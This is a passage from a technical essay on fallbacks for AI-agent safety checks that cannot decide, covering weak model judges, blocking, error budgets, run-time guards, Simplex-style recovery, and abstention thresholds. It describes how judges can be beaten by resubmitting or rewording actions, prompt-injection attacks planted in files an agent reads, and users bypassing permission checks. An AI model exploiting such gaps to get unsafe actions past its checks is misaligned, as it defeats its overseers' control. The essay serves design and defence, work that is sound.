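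The identity also assumes that the judge sees each action once. If an agent can resubmit a rejected action, its chance of acceptance rises with each attempt, as Bhardwaj and colleagues point out for any check that faces repeated attempts. With three independent attempts, a 10% miss rate becomes 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, and the judge in the example would accept about 27 unsafe actions instead of 10. A judge that always gives the same verdict on the same action avoids this, but only until the agent rewords the action.

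### "A weak check is better than none"

This is the usual argument for letting a weaker judge decide. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. The strong check leaves some unsafe actions undecided.
2. A weak check would catch some of them.
3. Catching some is better than catching none.
4. So the weak check should decide the undecided cases.

The step from 3 to 4 also assumes that the pipeline would accept every undecided case without the weak check. If the pipeline in the example fails open, this assumption holds and the judge cuts the accepted errors among undecided cases from 100 to 10. But if the pipeline fails closed, the judge raises them from 0 to 10.

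Anthropic says that whether auto mode's 17% miss rate is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". Auto mode is a substantial improvement for users who had switched off all permission prompts, but Anthropic calls it "arguably a regression" for those who carefully reviewed every action.

A better argument for the weak check is that the work it saves may outweigh the harm from the unsafe actions it lets through. Suppose the judge also wrongly rejects 10% of the safe undecided actions. It then releases 1,710 safe actions and 10 unsafe ones that blocking everything would have stopped. That is worth it if the average unsafe action does less than 171 times as much harm as the average safe one does good. This may well be true for edits to a scratch file, but it is much less plausible for commands that can delete a production database. In either case, the designer can no longer claim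 that no unsafe action gets through.

### "Anything undecided must be blocked"

The opposite argument starts from the safety property itself:

1. Everything the pipeline lets through must satisfy the property.
2. Nobody has shown that an undecided action satisfies it.
3. A blocked action cannot violate it.
4. So the pipeline should block every undecided action.

Saltzer and Schroeder gave a practical reason for refusing access by default in their 1975 tutorial on protecting information in computers. A design mistake in such a system tends to cause a wrongful refusal, which people quickly notice. If a system permits access by default, a mistake tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

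The argument works for a pipeline whose only job is to keep unsafe actions out. But blocking can itself cause harm, so the argument doesn't establish overall safety. In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the system that measured the rocket's orientation and movement, whose software failed to convert a number. The specification required the processor to shut down after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software, so it shut down too. According to the Board, the conversion error alone did not cause the loss, and the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal". ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* accordingly includes a rule that no sensor may stop sending best-effort data.

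Premise 3 fails if the property sets a deadline. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may go without a resource for more than a given number of seconds. A monitor cannot enforce this rule by stopping the program, because time keeps passing after the program stops. Industrial plants face similar limits. Misra and colleagues count "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid responses to poor evidence, but their evaluation can also specify when a delay is unsafe.

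The argument for blocking also assumes that people will not work around the block. Saltzer and Schroeder's own principles include making mechanisms easy enough that people use them routinely and correctly. Barcode checks in hospitals show what happens when a mechanism is hard to use. Nurses in many hospitals scan the drug package and the patient's wristband before giving a drug. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes*, a study of children's wards, found that many drugs had unreadable barcodes, often because liquid medicine had soiled the labels, and that the wristband printers often failed. The check then cannot decide, but the patient still needs the drug. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* cites earlier research that documented 15 kinds of workaround with 31 causes. Some staff attached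 copies of patients' barcodes to computer carts, so the scan still succeeded but no longer showed which patient was getting the drug.

Software users do much the same. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. These users were avoiding prompts, which are less of an obstacle than blocks, and Anthropic was arguing for its own alternative. Still, the figures are a reason to doubt that people will put up with a check that keeps interrupting them.

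If users bypass the pipeline because it blocks every undecided action, more unsafe actions can run than if a weak judge had decided those cases. Suppose the pipeline in the example blocks all 2,000 undecided actions, and frustrated users run a random 10% of them anyway. About 10 unsafe actions then run, as many as the weak judge would have accepted. If users instead switch off the whole pipeline for a quarter of all 10,000 actions, they also lose the strong check's protection, and about 45 of the 180 unsafe actions run. The pipeline's own record would show no failures, because these actions ran outside it.

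Whether to block an action when the check cannot decide depends on the pipeline. A designer who wants to block has to find out what the blocked actions were for and what people do when they are blocked. Blocking may still be worthwhile if it stops useful work but people rarely bypass it. In *Look Before You Leap*, the cautious editing tool correctly applied 51% of edits to files that had changed, compared with 98% for a tool that accepted approximate matches. The permissive tool put about 2.3% of its edits in the wrong place, so the cautious tool lost roughly 20 correct edits for each wrong one it avoided. That is a lot to lose if tests will catch the wrong edits later, but probably not much if nothing will.

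### Error budgets

So far the safety property has mostly been absolute, meaning that no unsafe action may get through. This rules out a fallback that sometimes accepts unsafe cases, but it also rules out a strong check that is only almost sound. If the strong check in the example missed 0.1% of unsafe actions, it would accept at least one in about 1 of every 13 batches containing 80 unsafe actions.

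A statistical property allows a stated number of errors, and the designer can assign part of that number to the fallback as its error budget. Suppose at most 1 in 1,000 proposed actions may be an accepted error. In a batch of 10,000, that allows 10. The strong check uses 0.08, which leaves 9.92 for the fallback. With 100 unsafe actions among the undecided, the highest permissible miss rate is

**(10 − 0.08) / 100 = 9.92%**

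so the judge with a 10% miss rate just fails. If the limit were 1 in 10,000, the fallback's budget would be 0.92 errors and its miss rate could be no higher than 0.92%.

A designer who has only the 10% judge could still meet the stricter limit by sending it fewer cases. With a budget of 0.92 errors, the judge can be given about 9 unsafe actions, or some 184 undecided actions if 5% are unsafe. The pipeline would block the other 1,816. It would make sense to choose the 184 from the kinds of action where blocking does the most damage, provided these are no riskier than the rest.

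Adding a veto can break a limit on the share of *accepted* actions that are unsafe, because rejecting safe actions raises that share. Suppose a pipeline accepts 1,999 safe actions and one unsafe one, or 1 in 2,000. If somebody adds a veto that rejects 1,500 of the safe actions and misses the unsafe one, the share becomes 1 in 500. The pipeline now breaks a 1-in-1,000 limit, although it accepts no more unsafe actions than before. Measuring accepted unsafe actions as a share of all proposed actions avoids this.

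The number of misses also varies between batches. If the judge's misses are independent, a judge that averages 10 misses per batch, exactly the limit, will exceed it in about four batches out of ten. To stay within the limit in 95% of batches, its miss rate would have to be about 6%. If its misses tend to cluster, for example because it misreads one common type of command, the rate would have to be lower still.

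The hardest part is finding out the fallback's miss rate. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a platform that used a model judge to screen training data. Its operators had treated the judge as working because it always returned a score, and the paper reports what it calls a "silent gate collapse". Even a test with no misses may prove little. Bhardwaj and colleagues' exact checks caught all 209 deliberately damaged cases in one test set, but this shows only that the miss rate on such cases is at most 1.8%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.92% would take more than 410 cases without a miss. When they tried new kinds of damage, the same checks missed 23.3% of cases.

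The test cases for an error budget should therefore be unsafe actions that the strong check actually left undecided. A judge's miss rate on ordinary actions may greatly understate its miss rate as a fallback, because the fallback receives only the cases that the strong check could not handle. The designer also needs to estimate how many undecided actions are unsafe, usually by thoroughly investigating a random sample of them. If 200 of the undecided actions in the example were unsafe instead of 100, the permissible miss rate would fall from 9.92% to 4.96%.

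### The fallbacks compared

The table covers the case where the strong check is sound. Its figures are for the 2,000 undecided actions in the example, with a judge that approves 10% of the unsafe ones and rejects 10% of the safe ones.

| Fallback | Preserves | Condition | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let everything through | A statistical property at most | The budget covers every unsafe undecided action | 100 accepted errors |
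| Block | Absolute and statistical properties | Blocking does not itself violate the property, and people do not bypass it | 1,900 safe actions blocked |
| Restrict | Absolute and statistical properties | The restricted action itself satisfies the property | Safe actions only partly carried out |
| Fetch missing evidence and rerun the strong check | Absolute and statistical properties | The evidence is reliable, and the pipeline blocks whatever stays undecided | Delay, and some safe actions still blocked |
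| Add a weaker judge that can only reject | Absolute properties, and limits per proposed action | Every action still needs the strong check's acceptance | 1,900 safe actions blocked, plus any the judge vetoes among the decided |
| Let a weaker judge accept | Statistical properties only | Its expected misses fit the error budget | 10 accepted errors and 190 safe actions blocked |
| Let a person accept | Statistical properties only | The person's misses, at the real workload, fit the error budget | Staff time, delay and the person's own errors |

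## Fallbacks that block, restrict or check at run time

A pipeline that blocks every undecided action never needs a weaker judge, but in the example of 10,000 actions it also stops 1,900 safe ones. Software and control engineers can recover some of the blocked work without letting a weaker judge accept anything, though each of their methods depends on an assumption that can fail. They let an undecided program start and test it as it runs, keep a way to return to a safe state, or permit only a limited version of the action.

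### What blocking costs

Blocking prevents much more useful work in some jobs than in others. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a company's written policy into a gate, which allows or blocks each tool call (a request to run a function such as `send_money`) that an agent proposes. A language model drafts the rules and ordinary code tests them for defects. After that, no model takes part in the decisions. The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so it ignores an agent's claim that the user has approved a payment.

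When the gate lacks a fact that a rule needs, the result depends on how the rule is written. A precondition blocks a call until something is true, such as "the user has confirmed", so it fails closed: if the fact is missing, the call stays blocked. A prohibition blocks a call only while something is true, such as "the recipient is unknown", so it fails open and does not block the call if the fact is missing. In a simulated office chat, one prohibition looked for an argument called `recipient`, which most of the tools it guarded did not have. It never blocked calls to those tools, and 15 of 105 attacks got through them. After an extra test at compile time found the mismatch and repaired the rule, no attacks got through them.

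In two simulations of customer service, blocking did not significantly reduce the share of tasks completed. Without the gate, 66.3% of the changes an agent made to airline bookings broke the policy, compared with 2.6% with the gate. The gated agent made only a third as many changes, yet it completed 47.6% of its tasks instead of 39.2%. That gain could be chance, but the agent became significantly more likely to succeed two, three or four times in a row. Many of the blocked changes would have made the task fail anyway, and each block returned an error naming the rule, so the agent could try something else. In retail, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9% of changes, with no significant effect on completed tasks.

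The results were much less even on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants an attacker's instructions in the files and messages an agent reads.

| Setting | Attacks succeeding, no gate | Attacks succeeding, gate | Ordinary tasks completed, no gate | Ordinary tasks completed, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
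| Office chat | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

Most of these rules let the agent write only to people, links and accounts that the user has named. Bank customers usually name the payee or have paid them before, which the banking rules also accept. In an office chat, people ask for things like a summary of the article a colleague posted, so the agent has to open a link that appears in the chat but not in the user's request. The gate cannot distinguish that link from a planted one. Even in banking, if a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the rules block the payment when the account number appears only in that file.

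Blocking keeps the safety property if the rules cover the property and a blocked call has no bad effects, but neither condition is guaranteed. Of the 40 violations that remained in retail, 21 broke two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules. In 8 of 288 attacked banking runs, the agent sent the money to someone already in the account's history, which the policy permits.

Blocking can also leave the agent unable to proceed. One draft rule blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the user, including the two lookups that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past it. The compiler's tests caught this, but they cover only one rule at a time, so two rules that pass can still each block the action needed to satisfy the other. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the tests, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

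### Letting the program run, with a check inside it

A similar problem arises when a compiler cannot prove that a program meets its specification. Rejecting the program can discard correct code, but accepting it can let errors through. *Hybrid Type Checking* (Flanagan, 2006) proposed a third option. The compiler tries to prove each condition in the specification, accepting the code if it succeeds and rejecting it if it finds that the condition is false. If it cannot decide, it accepts the code but inserts a test of the condition that runs when the program does.

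Flanagan's example is a function that copies an n-by-m table of numbers into one long array, which must have exactly n × m entries. Here it is in simplified form, with a mistake in the second line:

```
flatten(n, m, table):
    r = new_array(m * m)          # mistake: should be n * m
    copy the numbers in table into r
    require size(r) == n * m      # inserted by the compiler
    return r
```

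If the programmer had written `n * m`, the compiler would have proved the condition at once. With `m * n`, a prover with a rule that multiplication can be done in either order would prove it too. A weaker prover would return "maybe", and the compiler would insert a test that never fails. For `m * m`, a good prover finds a counterexample and the compiler rejects the program. With a weaker prover, the compiler inserts the test and the program runs. Given a 2-by-3 table, the program produces an array of nine entries where the specification requires six, and the test stops it before it returns the array. A 3-by-3 table passes because nine is the right size.

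This method never rejects a correct program, and it never lets the function return an array of the wrong size. Blocking every "maybe" also prevents wrong-sized arrays, but it can reject correct programs. An inserted test, however, protects only the steps that come after it. With a 3-by-2 table, the array has four entries for six numbers, so the copying goes wrong before the program reaches the test.

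Gronski, Knowles and colleagues (2006), in *Sage*, built a programming language on this idea and counted how many conditions its compiler left to such tests. They compiled eight small, correct programs, about 1,200 lines in all. With a theorem prover, the compiler settled 5,073 conditions and left 14 to run time. Without the prover, it left 125.

One example is a login function that accepts only letters and digits. The compiler cannot determine whether a user's input will qualify, so it inserts a run-time test. If someone enters "admin --" as a user name, the test halts the program before the database query runs. Without the test, the dashes would turn the rest of the query, including the password check, into a comment. The system also records the failure and rejects the same mistake at compile time from then on, so its coverage grows with use.

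Run-time tests can handle programs that no strong check can decide in advance. A guard on the forbidden operation makes it safe to run Pérez-Acle's Goldbach program without settling Goldbach's conjecture. The guard lets the search continue and stops the program if it finds a counterexample. Similarly, a pipeline that can test each deletion just before it happens need not prove that an agent's script will never delete anything outside its own folder.

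The guarantee assumes that the test comes before the harm and that stopping at that point is harmless. Suppose a script emails 1,000 customers and a test finds a forbidden address at number 600. The script has already sent 599 emails, so if the fault lies in the text of the email, the test came too late. Or suppose a script moves money between two accounts and fails a test after the withdrawal but before the deposit. Databases solve this by undoing the withdrawal, but many of the systems that agents use can't undo an action. Stopping also caused the damage on Ariane 5, when a processor shut down.

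### Passing on only the unproved part

Useful work is often lost when a checker returns an undecided verdict. A model checker, which explores the states a program can reach, may prove most of a program safe before it runs out of time, and then report only that it failed. In *Conditional Model Checking*, Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues (2011) had the checker instead report a condition, such that the program meets its specification as long as it stays in states where the condition is true. If the proof is complete, the condition is "true", which always holds.

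They illustrate this with a program that takes one of two branches. The first counts to a million and then asserts that the counter has reached a million. The second sets x to 5 and y to 6, multiplies them to get r, and asserts at line 13 that r is at least x. An analysis that reasons with general formulas can prove the first assertion without going round the loop a million times, but this one cannot handle multiplication of variables. It therefore reports

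**(line = 13) ⇒ (r ≥ x)**

which means that the program is safe provided r is at least x whenever it reaches line 13. A second analysis, which tracks actual numbers, sees immediately that 30 is at least 5. On its own it would have got stuck in the loop, but the condition tells it which branch to skip. Together the two analyses prove a program that neither could prove alone.

Passing the first analysis's condition to the second can save a lot of time. For nine versions of a program called `token_ring`, running the two analyses one after the other without this step hit the 15-minute time limit. With it, they produced an answer in 4 to 40 seconds.

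A run-time monitor could also use the condition to stop the program when it leaves the proved states. Or the pipeline could use it to decide what evidence to fetch. For example, if a check on an agent's deployment script returns "safe if the backup in step 4 exists", the pipeline only has to confirm that the backup exists. It can then release the script without asking a judge about the rest. If it can't confirm that the backup exists, it blocks the script as before.

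This works only if the condition lists every assumption the first check made. Beyer and colleagues point out that some well-known verification tools treat program variables as whole numbers with no upper limit. With such numbers, x + 1 is always greater than x, but adding 1 to a 32-bit variable at its maximum typically produces a large negative number. If the condition does not mention this limit, the second check will skip the place where the program fails. Beyer and colleagues therefore added a component that writes the limits into the condition. Similarly, a proof about how an agent's script affects a folder may assume that no other program changes the folder meanwhile, and the next check will not receive that assumption unless someone writes it down.

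### Keeping a way back

A guard that acts at the moment of violation acts too late for a moving vehicle, which cannot stop instantly. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, acts earlier. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of the first and the features of the second.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. One sorting program is fast but unverified, the other slow but proved correct. The fast one may only rearrange the list, and a simple test then confirms that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. (Because the fast program may only rearrange, it cannot return the empty list that satisfied the faulty specification in Amster and colleagues' example.)

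A program can check whether a list has been sorted correctly, but there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's solution is to run the command anyway, as long as a simple, verified controller could still rescue the system afterwards. Any command that might put the system beyond rescue is rejected, and the others get "the benefit of doubt".

To make this exact, *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a set R of recoverable states. From any state in R, the simple controller can keep the system within R, and every state in R satisfies the safety constraints. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) gives the switching condition. The system is in state x, and the complex controller proposes command u for the next control period, which lasts η seconds. The simple controller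 must take over if

**Reach≤η(x, u) ∩ U ≠ ∅  or  Reach=η(x, u) ⊄ R**

where U is the set of unsafe states and Reach is the set of states the system might get into. The first part covers commands that might cause an unsafe state during the period. The second covers commands that might leave the system, at the end of the period, where the simple controller could no longer guarantee a rescue.

The proof considers one period at a time. If the system starts a period in R and the condition is false, it stays safe throughout the period and ends in R. If the condition is true, the simple controller takes over while the system is still in R, which is enough to keep the system safe.

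In an invented example, a cart is moving towards a wall at 10 metres per second. Its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so at speed v it needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop, which is 10 metres at its current speed. The control period is half a second and the wall is 18 metres away. If the complex controller commands a constant speed, the cart will be 13 metres from the wall at the end of the period and will still need 10 metres to stop, so the command goes through. If it commands an acceleration of 4 metres per second every second, the cart will be 12.5 metres from the wall, moving at 12 metres per second, and will need 14.4 metres to stop. The simple controller therefore brakes now, even though the cart would not have hit the wall in that half second.

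Aircraft use the same principle. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the older 747's. According to Sha, when the sophisticated controller is flying the aircraft, it should stay within the range of conditions in which the simpler one can keep the aircraft stable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

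Simplex needs its own rule for cases it cannot decide, because calculating what the system might do can take too long. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) mentions versions that check each proposed command sequence as the system runs and use a stored safe sequence if the check doesn't finish in time. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the simple controller to stabilise the system before control returns to the complex controller.

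The guarantee depends on three conditions. The system must start in R. The simple controller and the switch must both run correctly in every control cycle, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses, so an operating system crash can remove the protection. The designer's model of the physics must also be right. For example, if ice on the track means the brakes slow the cart by only 2 metres per second every second, the cart needs 25 metres to stop. By the time it is 18 metres from the wall, it has already left R and the switch has not detected it.

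The proof holds for any complex controller. In one of Sha's examples, the controller is a hospital patient who can press a button for more morphine, and it could equally be an AI agent. The hard part is finding R. For an agent that works on files, R could be the states that a tested restore procedure can repair. The agent may then edit anything that a snapshot covers, without anyone having to decide whether each edit is good. Deleting the snapshot harms none of the files, but it leads out of R, so the switch should block it. Sending an email whose contents could do harm also leads out of R, because no procedure can make the recipient forget them.

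Some systems may have no recoverable states. Suppose an agent manages a patient's drug infusion, and both continuing and stopping it could be dangerous. If no simple treatment is safe for the patient in their current condition, Simplex cannot guarantee safety.

### Stopping when conditions change

The cart's designer can calculate its stopping distance, but no similar calculation is available for a controller that has learned by copying an expert. Such a controller may do badly when conditions change, as on the icy track. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) ask whether it can learn to recognise when this is happening and stop.

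Their learner has full recordings of an expert in one environment, including every action. In a second environment, where the same actions may have different results, it sees only the situations the expert passed through. For a self-driving car, the second set might be dashcam footage from another city, without the steering data. In its simplest form, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Keep every candidate controller that agrees with all of the expert's recorded actions.
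2. Choose one of them to drive.
3. Use the recordings from the second environment to choose a small group of other candidates as validators.
4. Let the chosen controller act while every validator would do the same, and stop at the first disagreement.

In familiar conditions the candidates nearly always agree, because the recordings have ruled out most of the ones that would disagree. On a snowy bend, where the recordings don't show what to do, some would brake and others would steer. The theory assumes that one of the candidates is the expert, so whenever the chosen controller is about to depart from what the expert would do, at least one candidate disagrees with it. Goel and colleagues prove that a small group of validators catches most of these departures before they happen.

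The guarantee is that the controller rarely stops in the first environment, and that in the second it incurs little more cost before stopping than the expert would have. How much more depends on the amount of data. With a million candidates and a million recordings of each kind, the theorem limits unnecessary stops to under 1% of runs and the extra cost to about 7% of the most a run can cost, with 95% confidence. Reducing that 7% to 0.1% would take more than four billion recordings of each kind. These are worst-case figures, and a real controller may do much better, but the theorem alone would not support a safety property of 1 in 1,000.

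A more serious limitation is that the theorem counts losses only up to the moment of stopping. Goel and colleagues give the example of a car that safely pulls over in a blizzard. But pulling over on ice is difficult, and a car that gave up control in the middle lane would satisfy the theorem just as well. Similarly, a software agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave the old copy deleted and the new one incomplete.

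Learned stopping therefore needs a fallback like Simplex. The system can use disagreement between validators to decide when to hand over control, but the designer still has to make sure that a safe controller can take over at that point. For the database, this might mean keeping the old copy until the new one has passed its tests.

### Allowing a narrower action

A pipeline can also replace an undecided action with a more limited one. The limited version must still satisfy the safety property, so a restriction that works for one property may be useless for another.

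Read-only access to a database, for example, prevents an agent from deleting it, whatever commands the agent tries. But it does not keep customers' details confidential, because the agent can still read a customer's file and repeat it in an answer.

A sandbox, an isolated copy of a system, lets an agent run anything as long as nothing outside depends on the results. The copy must have no working passwords or network connections that reach the original. Its protection ends when the results leave the sandbox. If an agent writes a program there and someone then installs it on the company's servers, installing it is a new action that needs its own check.

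The pipeline can also remove tools that a task does not seem to need. Yu and colleagues tested such a filter on the banking tasks. It cut the attack success rate from 46.5% to 11.8%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 79.2% to 58.3%. With their gate instead, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed 70.8% of ordinary tasks. The filter decides once per task, so it sometimes removes a tool that the user's task requires. If it keeps the payment tool, an attacker can use it too. A gate that examines each payment can allow some and block others.

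Another possibility is to restrict the model. Anthropic's announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) describes launching Fable 5 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The user still gets an answer, which is much better than a refusal when the request was harmless. This fallback protects against harm that takes more skill than the weaker model has. Developers can only estimate that skill by testing, so the fallback can usually support a statistical property but not an absolute one. It may make things worse where the danger comes from mistakes. A request for help with a drug dose, for example, should probably not go to the model that is more likely to get it wrong. The safeguards also have to recognise risky requests, since any they miss go to the stronger model.

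Finally, the pipeline can carry out an action in a way that someone can undo. It might move files to a recycling folder instead of deleting them, or hold a payment until the evening. Unsafe actions can then run, and the safety property is only that their effects do not become permanent. Suppose the pipeline runs all 2,000 undecided actions in the example this way, including the 100 unsafe ones, and a later review catches 90 of those in time. The other 10 become permanent, which is as many as the weaker judge would have accepted.

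The safer design is to undo every action automatically at the deadline unless the strong check has accepted it by then. Unsafe effects then can't become permanent by default, but safe actions that are still undecided are undone too. This works only if nobody relies on the provisional result before the deadline. For example, a warehouse may ship the goods before the pipeline cancels the order. Leaks are even harder to undo. Although the owner of a leaked password can change it, nobody can make a leaked medical record secret again.

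## Abstention thresholds and what they guarantee

The pipelines described so far mostly treat the set of undecided cases as fixed. But many checks, including most model judges, can attach a confidence score to every verdict, and the designer can then set an abstention threshold, the score below which a case counts as undecided. Raising the threshold usually leaves fewer errors among the decided cases but sends more cases to the fallback.

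### When a verdict is worth giving

Xu traces the standard rule to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. Suppose a wrong verdict costs 1, abstaining costs d, and a right verdict costs nothing. If the most likely verdict has probability p of being right, giving it costs 1 − p on average. Giving it is therefore better than abstaining when 1 − p is less than d, that is, when

**p > 1 − d**

If abstaining is a tenth as bad as making an error, the check should give a verdict only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

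In training, designers usually express the same trade-off as rewards: 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong one. The expected reward for answering is p − λ(1 − p), which is positive when

**p > λ/(1 + λ)**

A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 9 at 90%, and a penalty of 999 at 99.9%.

Oversight can make two kinds of error with very different consequences, but it can often ask a human reviewer instead of deciding itself. Let q be the probability that an action is unsafe, and assume for now that the reviewer is always right.

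| Choice | Cost if unsafe | Cost if safe | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | C | 0 | qC |
| Block | 0 | B | (1 − q)B |
| Review | r | r | r |

Review is cheaper than accepting when q is above r/C, and cheaper than blocking when q is below 1 − r/B. It therefore pays when

**r/C < q < 1 − r/B**

With C = 1,000, B = 10 and r = 2, the range is 0.002 to 0.8. An action with a 5% chance of being unsafe would cost 50 to accept, 9.5 to block and 2 to review. If nobody can review it, the pipeline should accept an action only when q is below B/(B + C), which is about 0.0099. (A reviewer who makes mistakes narrows the range in which review pays.)

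In the example of 10,000 actions, the 2,000 undecided ones would cost 100,000 to accept, 19,000 to block and 4,000 to review. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) gives a break-even price for review, which is the saving in error costs per case divided by the share of cases reviewed. In this example, reviewing is better than blocking if it costs less than 9.5 per action reviewed.

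These rules minimise cost, but they don't guarantee that a safety property holds. With the figures above, the pipeline accepts without review any action with less than a 1 in 500 chance of being unsafe. If many actions are close to that limit, the pipeline will break a safety property that allows at most 1 unsafe action in 1,000, even though it follows the cost rule.

### Why the raw score is not enough

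Chow's rule needs a probability, and a judge's score may be far from the true probability that its verdict is right. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had four language models judge which of two chatbot answers people preferred. On MT-Bench, one of their sets of comparisons, they kept only the verdicts to which a judge gave at least 90% probability, and between 18% and 25% of these were wrong. Scores can also be too low. In *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, Basu (2026) tested a small classifier that sorts requests to a personal assistant. On one benchmark its scores mostly lay between 0.15 and 0.65, although over 90% of its answers were right.

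Rescaling the scores can fix this kind of error. Basu's rescaling cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.515 to 0.040. But rescaling can't help if the judge's confidence scores are as high for its wrong verdicts as for its right ones.

A risk–coverage curve shows how well a score separates right verdicts from wrong ones. It plots selective risk, the error rate among decided cases, against coverage, the share of cases decided, as the confidence threshold is lowered. If a judge is wrong on 10% of cases but its score ranks every right verdict above every wrong one, it can decide 90% of cases without an error. With a useless score, its risk is about 10% at every level of coverage. Rescaling the scores without reordering the cases leaves the curve unchanged, which is why calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors, as Rabanser (2025) explains in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*.

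Asking a judge how confident it is can be useless. In *SCOPE*, a right verdict had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one 45% to 50% of the time, no better than chance. Badshah and colleagues got 69% to 82% by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaging its internal probabilities. If a judge prefers whichever answer comes first, the average moves towards 50% and the judge abstains. Averaging doesn't help when the judge is confidently wrong in both orders, or when it confidently picks a side although the evidence conflicts, as in Xu's experiments.

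### Setting a threshold from labelled cases

A designer can set a threshold without trusting the scores as probabilities, by testing the check on cases whose right answers are known. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, use a method that works like this:

1. Choose the highest acceptable selective risk, α, and the acceptable chance that the calibration misleads, δ. Both are 5% in the example below.
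2. Collect labelled cases that resemble the ones the check will face, and record its verdict and score on each.
3. For each candidate threshold, count the cases it decides, m, and the wrong verdicts among them, w.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true selective risk.
5. Among the thresholds whose bound is at most α, choose the one that decides the most cases.

Step 4 is necessary because a threshold may have few errors by luck. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the error rate R that solves

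**P(at most w errors in m cases, if the true rate is R) = δ**

If the true error rate were higher than R, the chance of seeing so few errors would be below 5%. With no errors, the equation is (1 − R)^m = δ.

Here is an invented example with 500 labelled cases.

| Lowest score that counts | Cases decided | Wrong | Observed risk | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 4.7% |
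| 0.95 | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| 0.80 | 400 | 20 | 5.0% | 7.2% |
| No threshold | 500 | 50 | 10.0% | 12.5% |

The designer should choose 0.95, which gives a coverage of 40%. A threshold of 0.80 has twice the coverage and an acceptable observed risk, but a true risk of 6% could easily have produced the 20 errors seen at that threshold.

Each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so a designer who tries many thresholds and keeps the best may well pick one whose bound is too low by chance. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. In the example, each of the five thresholds would get 1%, the bound at 0.95 would rise to 5.7%, and none of the thresholds would qualify. *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, by Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, corrects for choosing among thresholds in a system that looks for misquoted Islamic scripture.

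A better method is to fix the order of the thresholds before looking at the data, test them from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%. The designer chooses a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. In the example, 0.99 and 0.95 pass and 0.90 fails, so the designer can choose 0.95 after all. Testing in order made the largest difference in Basu's comparison, raising coverage on one benchmark from 74% to 94% at a 10% limit.

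*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* does not make either correction in its main results. It searches many pairs of thresholds and keeps the pair with the most coverage, whereas its theorem covers a pair fixed in advance. The paper reports a corrected version separately. Averaged over 100 random splits of the data, the selective risk stayed within the limit in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset, but these averages do not show how often a single calibration exceeded the limit.

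### A looser rule, and a gap in its proof

*SCOPE* uses a rule that leaves fewer cases undecided. It comes from conformal risk control, a family of methods that limit the average loss on a new case. Each right verdict adds α to a safety margin, each wrong one subtracts 1 − α, and the margin must be at least 1. This amounts to

**w + 1 ≤ αm**

In the example, the threshold of 0.90 now passes, because 10 is less than 15, which is 5% of 300. The threshold of 0.80 fails, because 21 is more than 20. Coverage is therefore 60% instead of 40%.

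The trade-off is a weaker guarantee. The Clopper–Pearson method gives 95% confidence in the threshold the designer chose, whereas *SCOPE* guarantees only that the risk is within the limit on average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. Any one of those sets may produce a threshold that is too low.

Even this average does not always hold. The proof in *SCOPE* assumes that a new case will on average do as well at the chosen threshold as the calibration cases did, but the designer chose that threshold because the calibration cases did well there. Suppose a judge is wrong 30% of the time however confident it is, and the error limit is 10%. No threshold can meet the limit, so the judge should always abstain. Yet in about 3% of calibrations (0.7^10), its ten most confident verdicts will all be right, and the rule will accept a threshold. Whenever the rule accepts one, 30%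 of the verdicts it lets through are wrong.

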